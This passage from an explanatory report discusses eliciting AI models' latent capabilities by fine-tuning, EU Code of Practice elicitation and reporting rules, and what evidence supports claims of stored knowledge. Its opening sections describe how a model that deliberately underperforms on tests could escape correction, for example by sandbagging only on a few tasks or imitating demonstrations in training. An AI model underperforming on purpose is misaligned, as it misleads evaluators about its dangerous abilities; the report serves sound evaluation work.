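2. Underperforming gives it a lower reward or a higher loss during training.
3. Training removes the underperformance, and the improvement carries over to the test tasks.

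The first assumption can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a tester has ten dangerous tasks, trains on a random five and tests on the rest, and the model underperforms on only one of the ten. That task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the model never underperforms during training, so training can't correct the underperformance. Using more tasks helps, but a tester may make the training and test tasks different to avoid teaching the answers, which makes it easier for a model to treat them differently. A random split of similar facts, such as the river questions, largely avoids this conflict.

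The second assumption can fail if people can't demonstrate or recognize the model's best work. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to imitate people might make them worse at the tasks. If a model can recognize which text it wrote, it could also imitate human demonstrations well during training but underperform when it writes the whole answer.

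Even training that penalizes underperformance may leave it in place if the model underperforms on only a few of many tasks, because the effect on the average loss is tiny. Redwood Research therefore treats the effectiveness of elicitation as an empirical question and suggests testing it on models built to underperform, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues. Such tests can only show that a method recovers abilities researchers have already seen, so they are less informative about more advanced abilities.

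### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission describes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for new models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was to begin a year later.

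Developers who sign the Code agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk that they underestimate a model or that it deceives its testers. The Code lists fine-tuning as one method, along with better prompts, more computing power per answer, and tools. It doesn't explicitly require fine-tuning in every test. But in the scenarios they consider, developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If those people could fine-tune it, a test based on prompting alone would be hard to justify. Under the elicitation rules, developers don't have to show whether an ability was latent or taught.

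Developers also have to leave a safety margin for abilities that their tests may have missed. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 60% on a 157-question test, and the fine-tuned model scores 58%. The 95% interval for this score reaches about 66%, so the model's true accuracy could be above the limit. The interval doesn't account for stored knowledge that the fine-tuning failed to reach, so the margin needs to be wider than sampling error alone would require.

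The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which Future of Life Institute reproduces online, also commits developers to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and developers have to explain their assumptions. An emergence law could contribute to such an estimate, but its fourfold range may cover only the next model.

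Developers report elicitation in different ways. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with what eight developers had reported. One entry lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores based on five attempts in weapons tests. Both can raise a score without any fine-tuning, so readers need to know about them before comparing two models. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is meant to help testers avoid underestimating models.

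### Claims that the evidence can support

The table below gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports on its own.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A better prompt raises the score, but nobody has fine-tuned the model | The model can already give these answers, provided the prompt doesn't supply them | How much more fine-tuning would reveal |
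| The model quickly learns the facts it trains on | It can learn these facts quickly with these training settings | Whether it had stored any of them |
| Accuracy rises on held-out facts | Training on other facts improved the answers, and stored knowledge is a likely cause | How much came from answer format, shortcuts or common answers |
| Accuracy on held-out facts rises more than in a well-matched reference model | The model had relevant knowledge that the best prompt tried did not bring out | Whether it had stored each fact or inferred some from others |
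| Accuracy on held-out facts does not rise | This method did not bring out the facts | Whether they are absent or stored where the method can't reach them |

A low excess description length (EDL) together with a large improvement would strengthen the case for elicitation, but it can't replace the reference model.

An assessment of published weights needs the highest score that a realistic attacker could reach and the resources needed to reach it, whether or not that score reflects latent knowledge. For a model that outsiders can only prompt, the claims in the first and fourth rows are the most useful, because they concern what is already in the deployed weights. A developer who wants to show that unlearning worked needs the claim in the last row, along with evidence that the method would have found the knowledge if it were still there.

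### What a report should state

The Code requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited a model's abilities, how they scored the tests and what access the evaluators had. They must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Evaluators should have enough computing power and suitable access to the model, including a version with few safeguards where one exists. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

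To check a claim about latent knowledge, other researchers would need more detail:

- which version of the model the testers used, and whether it refused or declined any questions;
- who had access to the weights during the test, whether the testers could train all of them or only use a company's fine-tuning service, and who will have access after release;
- every prompt they tried, how they chose the best one, and whether the model could reason or use tools before answering;
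- the training and test questions, how the testers separated them, and what they did to find leaks;
- the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and trained weights, including for runs that failed;
- how they chose the stopping point, and the scores after each epoch;
- the reference model's scores before and after the same training, and how closely it matches the target;
- the individual answers before and after training, with the grading rules and the number of repeated runs.

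Some details of the fine-tuning may be too dangerous to publish. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the fine-tuned weights private. A developer can then give the full details to independent evaluators and publish what the evaluators were able to check. Evaluators who could only send prompts to the model can confirm the prompted baseline but not the fine-tuning result.
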